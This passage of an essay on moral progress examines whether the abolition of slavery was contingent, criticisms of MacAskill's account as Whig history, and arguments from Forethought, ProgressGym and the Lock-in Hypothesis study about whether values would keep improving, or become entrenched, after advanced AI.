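Brown has described the odds differently at different times. In *Moral Capital*, in a passage MacAskill quotes, he called the British movement a historical accident that "just as easily might never have occurred". In 2022 he told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely", given where the world had been in the eighteenth. But he told Asterisk, when discussing abolition in the Americas and today's consensus against slavery, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". In both interviews he said that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

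Some of the difference may come from the date from which the odds are judged. Brown thinks the least likely step was the appearance of a movement, and that once there was one, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely. Abolition could therefore have been improbable in 1750 and quite probable by 1790. This doesn't fully reconcile the statements, though, and it would be unwise to rely much on the phrase "very unlikely". Brown consistently denies that abolition was a natural product of modernisation. He is equally firm that it was real progress, although he adds that European powers later used their record against slavery to excuse colonising Africa.

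A claim that abolition was inevitable should also specify by when. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leading abolitionist, would reportedly have been satisfied to see slavery end within seventy years. MacAskill suggests that if we could rerun history, abolition might sometimes take centuries longer, or even millennia. Such a delay would have been a catastrophe for many millions of people, but it is compatible with moral progress being inevitable and very slow. It is much harder to show that abolition might never have happened than that it could easily have failed in the nineteenth century, and longtermists who worry about permanently bad values need something closer to the harder claim.

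### Is MacAskill's account Whig history?

MacAskill denies that progress is inevitable, but some critics think he tells its story much as nineteenth-century historians did. Wyman-McCarthy writes that MacAskill agrees with the essence of Lecky's praise, if not with its triumphalist tone. Logos accuses him of retelling "the old nineteenth century story of the history of progress". In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) says that if he were a Marxist, he would charge MacAskill with "right-Hegelian idealism". The complaint resembles Butterfield's, but Schliesser doesn't mention him, and Logos draws on the German philosophers Walter Benjamin and Theodor Adorno.

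Schliesser objects to MacAskill's choice of hero, Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who shamed slaveholders with theatrical protests. MacAskill never mentions Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. Schliesser complains that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery, rather than revolution, war or "the buying off of slaveowners". He also thinks MacAskill plays down earlier and non-Quaker critics of slavery, such as Thomas Tryon, whom Lay greatly admired.

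MacAskill's text answers some of this. He writes that a full account would cover "countless acts of resistance, subversion, and bravery by enslaved people", and he lists enslaved rebels among those who together ended slavery. He discusses the payment to slaveholders, though mainly to show how much abolition cost. He also points out that slavery in China kept returning after rulers tried to restrict or abolish it, so progress there was not steady. Brown asks why the earlier critics had so little effect. According to IBW21's *American Slavery and the Relentless Unforeseen*, popular disgust at the slave trade went back to the seventeenth century but was long "too feeble to produce political action".

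The objection to Lay as a hero is harder to answer. MacAskill presents him as a model for people who want to change morality today, but Logos points out that MacAskill omits Lay's politics. Marcus Rediker, the biographer MacAskill relies on, says that Lay wanted abolition as part of a wider revolution against the values of the marketplace. Without those politics, Lay looks more like MacAskill's allies in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways of helping others. Whig historians made Luther resemble modern liberals in much the same way.

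MacAskill explains that he says little about slave resistance because he is asking whether abolition was contingent, so he focuses on the parts of the story that seem unexpected. He quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious". This focus is reasonable for explaining why a campaign began in Britain, but it is a poor way to judge how contingent abolition was as a whole, because it leaves out the most predictable pressure against slavery, which Cohen's argument depends on.

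## Would values keep improving after transformative AI?

MacAskill has since argued that past moral progress, even where it was real, is weak evidence about values after advanced AI. He and Fin Moorhouse make the case in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. These people would have to want whatever is best, not just some particular good thing such as an end to poverty, and be ready to change course if what is best turns out to be something else.

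MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set the standard this high because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, as an earlier essay in the same series argued. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet planes are common because engineers were trying to build them. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people expect humanity to aim this well. Some even think that a world under a single ruler would have quite a good chance of ending up close to the best one.

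Values could keep improving for centuries and still end up far from the best ones. So the essay's doubts count more against the hope that progress will lead us to the best values than against modest further progress.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that prevailing views on slavery, democracy and women have improved over the last few centuries. But they also raise the circularity objection. A footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates it with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand at different points along a beach at sunset and one marvels that the line of light on the water points straight at him.

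The essay never mentions Butterfield. Searches have found no other writers on AI who cite him or use the term "Whig history", though Armstrong raised the same doubt about moral progress in his own terms. Butterfield's criticism differs slightly from MacAskill and Moorhouse's. He complained about how historians choose their material, whereas they point out that we are products of the history we are judging.

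Even if values have converged, the causes may not last. The Forethought essay offers three possible explanations. First, liberal values may have spread in one big wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Second, liberal values may have spread because they help industrial economies grow, an advantage they could lose once AI makes human labour worthless. Third, countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. Such pressure can change what people sincerely believe. In 1890, while the US government was pressing Mormons to give up polygamy, the president of their church received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

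Popper's warning about trends applies to all three explanations, but AI most directly threatens the second. The size of the threat depends on which feature of industrial society changed people's values. If governments and employers treated ordinary people better because they needed their work, AI removes that reason. If people became more tolerant because they were richer and safer, AI might make them richer and safer still. OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, suggested something similar, that people who escape poverty and childhood abuse have more capacity to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that even among the ultra-wealthy, thinking about ethics competes with other uses of leisure time.

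The essay also argues that we overlook moral regress, partly because pointing it out often means defending views that are now taboo. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in them. Prisons hold far more people than they used to. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might object to small families, since the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit all these examples are disputable. The last will persuade few people who aren't already total utilitarians, but factory farming is much harder to dismiss for anyone who thinks animal suffering matters at all.

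Whatever drove past reforms may not correct the wrongs that remain. Many reforms owed a great deal to victims who protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this. Digital minds (computer systems that might have experiences and interests of their own) may never do it either, because their makers could design them not to complain and even to enjoy their servitude.

The history of abolition partly supports this worry. Cohen thought slavery was hard to maintain because slaves resisted it, and a contented digital servant would put no such pressure on its owner. People do sometimes campaign on behalf of others, as Clarkson and the British petitioners did against slavery. But they could learn from former slaves what slavery was like, whereas a digital mind might only repeat what its makers had trained it to say.

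### Could AI make people wiser or kinder?

Optimists can point out that people already agree on many things, such as the value of health, wealth and autonomy. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these things are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases today, but eventually the first might want a future of undifferentiated bliss that the second considers nearly worthless.

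They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start from the same spot and go 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. A footnote models this as a random walk, so a hundred times as much reflection would typically leave people ten times as far apart. The model leaves out any pull towards the truth, which many optimists are counting on, so it illustrates the pessimistic view but doesn't give it much support.

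Superintelligent advice might supply that pull. Nick Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. AI systems could be far better at it, and could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning behind many moral disputes. Michael Dickens is especially hopeful about this in Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), though he isn't replying to Forethought. He expects that discovering facts could settle almost all moral disagreements. For example, some theories treat creating a new person as quite different from changing an existing person's life. Dickens thinks these theories must be false if personal identity turns out to have no metaphysical meaning.

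Dickens admits that facts cannot settle some claims, including the claim that all beings' experiences matter equally. This is a large exception, because masters and slaves disagreed about exactly that. He worries most that the people in control may not care about helping others.

The Forethought essay raises a similar worry that people may treat AI advisers the way politicians treat human ones. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. People may also keep acting on their current values even if they suspect that reflection would change them. For example, someone who suspects that after very long reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger would probably still buy their partner a birthday present.

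The advice may also be poor. In the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant warned that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy, because training requires huge amounts of data or quick feedback and philosophy offers little of either. Such an AI might be better at persuading people of bad arguments than at finding good ones. Another participant replied that AI systems had been pretty good at philosophy so far, and expected philosophy to speed up more than the experimental sciences because its only input is thought.

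Abundance could also make altruism less of a sacrifice. Suppose that people get utility U = f(x) + y from spending x on themselves and y on others, where each extra pound they spend on themselves adds less utility than the one before. They will spend on themselves until another pound would add no more utility than giving it away, and then give away the rest. If they reach that point at, for example, £50,000 a year, someone with £100,000 a year gives away half and someone with £1 billion gives away 99.995 per cent.

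The idea that people will turn to altruism once their selfish desires are met doesn't fit how billionaires behave today. The Forethought essay estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of those earnings. The comparison is a little harsh because they reinvest most of their income, and their giving is perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, according to a footnote. A more serious problem for the idea is that some selfish desires may have no limit. People might want to collect galaxies, or to own more of them than their rivals do.

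Patient altruists might also come to own more of the world, because people who care about future generations tend to save and invest more. But selfish people and fanatics can be patient too, and the biggest decisions may come before anyone's savings have time to grow. OscarD suggested that, even without greater wealth, a few people looking for the moral truth could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse answered that this works only if the better views are also more persuasive, which they may not be.

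### Does it matter whether moral realism is true?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is that even if moral realism is true, and there is a correct view to converge on, people might not act on it. The correct view would probably strike most people as very weird, and they might believe it without caring. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they might avoid learning the truth, much as they avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity.

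*Against Coercion* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of what moral realism would mean for AI. A human, an extraterrestrial and an AI will all reach the same result from a correct mathematical proof. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would adopt them, whether or not its designers wanted it to. This argument assumes that an AI will act on the moral truths it discovers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even people would.

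If moral realism is false, there is no independent moral truth for people to converge on. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best, including a vast number that nobody has ever had. To agree, they would also have to reflect in the same way, for instance by weighing intuition against simplicity in the same way. The Forethought essay argues that shared human preferences are far too weak to guarantee such agreement, which it compares to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

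This part of the argument relies heavily on the target being narrow. If many different futures are nearly as good as the best one, people can disagree about the perfect experience without losing much. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader called Rafael accepted that the target is narrow but asked why we should aim at it if we will probably miss, instead of reliably improving existing society. Moorhouse hoped that people pursuing either aim would do much the same things, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He also stressed that a future with only a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be vastly better than the present.

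### Trading between moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. Even if only a minority came to hold the right values, they could bargain with everyone else. Environmentalists might control the Earth and preserve its ecosystems, while utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies, and both groups would get most of what they wanted. AI could help by making contracts that nobody can break.

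Such bargains become harder if several groups each want as many resources as they can get. Groups might also make threats, such as threatening to create something another group finds terrible unless it gives them what they want. Suppose people used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats. If good and bad things matter equally, the loss is small. If bad things matter 100 times as much, that 1 per cent outweighs all the good people could do with the other 99. Trade also depends on power being spread out, because a small ruling group may include nobody with the right values. In Butterfield's example, religious liberty also depended on neither side being able to get rid of the other.

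The prospect of trade has made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. The arguments behind the new essay first moved him close to 10 per cent, and he later settled on 5–10 per cent. A figure of 10 per cent could mean a one-in-ten chance of a nearly ideal future and a nine-in-ten chance of one worth almost nothing by comparison. His estimate is a best guess rather than a calculation, and it leaves out the risk of futures with suffering on an enormous scale, which he calls a big caveat.

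### Should we keep our values open?

An early decision could rule out the best futures before anyone has had time to reflect. Value lock-in might happen, for example, if one government built its own values into the AI systems that ran its army and economy, and made them very hard to replace. MacAskill thinks we should avoid locking in even our own values because, as Joshua Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, future generations may disagree with us and "will likely have greater insight than we do".

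This is in tension with his doubts about moral progress. If values merely drift, later generations will have no more insight than we do, and their values will probably look worse by our standards. Someone who believed this might want to lock in today's values while they still could. Moorhouse describes a related "humanity forever" view, that a great future must have recognisably human values.

A simple model shows that the argument for openness needs more than the premise that we are fallible. We can support that premise without assuming that later generations were wiser, because different generations have confidently held moral views that contradict each other. At least some of them were wrong, and we may be wrong too.

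Suppose a moral question has a right and a wrong answer, and our present answer has probability p of being right. If the question stays open, each generation has a chance c of correcting a wrong answer and a chance d of abandoning a right one. After many generations, the probability that society has the right answer will be close to c / (c + d), whatever it believed at the start. So in the long run, leaving the question open is better than locking in our present answer only if c / (c + d) is greater than p.

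If we are 90 per cent sure of our answer, waiting is justified only if corrections are more than nine times as likely as corruptions. If values drift, so that corrections and corruptions are equally likely, the long-run probability of being right is one half, and we should lock in any answer that we think is more likely right than wrong. If we are only guessing, waiting is justified even if corrections are slightly more likely than corruptions.

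The argument for openness therefore holds even without a general trend of moral progress, as long as some process corrects more errors than it introduces. Free debate and better information might do that even if they rarely drove moral change in the past. The argument for openness is also much stronger for some moral questions, such as what we owe to digital minds, than for others, such as whether slavery is wrong.

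Two other reasons to keep the future open don't depend on moral progress. The people able to lock in their values may not share ours. Openness also, as Stein says, respects the autonomy of future people, though it is itself a value that they may regret.

### Training AI to follow moral change

AI could entrench today's values without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots on what people now write and prefer, and the chatbots' answers may make people more confident in the same views. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed training AI to learn how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English, and used it to train 18 language models, two for each of nine centuries. They scored each model's values on 19 dimensions.

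Each historical model stands in for the people of its century, and an AI system encounters the models in chronological order. In one test, the system has to keep up with the simulated people's changing values, and in another, it has to predict later ones. In a third, it influences the simulated people, and the researchers check whether it has moved their values towards those of later centuries.

The team described its approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. This is true in that nobody told the AI to favour a particular value, such as equality. But the second and third tests measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, and give the latest centuries the most weight. They therefore treat later values as better by definition, which is the kind of assumption that Butterfield accused Whig historians of making and then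 forgetting. If a similar test had ended in 1700, it would have counted any growing acceptance of the Atlantic slave trade as progress.

Forecasting from the trend did not work especially well either. On the test of anticipating later values, a method that only tracked current values scored highest, at 31.7, while the best method that extrapolated scored 31.3. Qiu and colleagues called their results exploratory and acknowledged that the historical models had limited ability to reflect real trends in values.

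Tianyi Qiu, who led ProgressGym, has since studied with other co-authors whether AI entrenches people's views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) begins with a mathematical model in which people and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI pools people's opinions and reports the result, and people treat the report as independent evidence although it partly repeats what they told it. In a group of N agents including the AI, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from other sources, both of which could prevent this.

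The team then looked for the effect in about 838,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over a year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates the team had data for. An analysis of individual heavy users pointed towards less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

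Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and people who raise a narrower range of ideas with a chatbot don't necessarily hold a narrower range of beliefs. But if the effect is real, it would make later generations less likely to correct our moral mistakes, even if nobody decided to lock in values.
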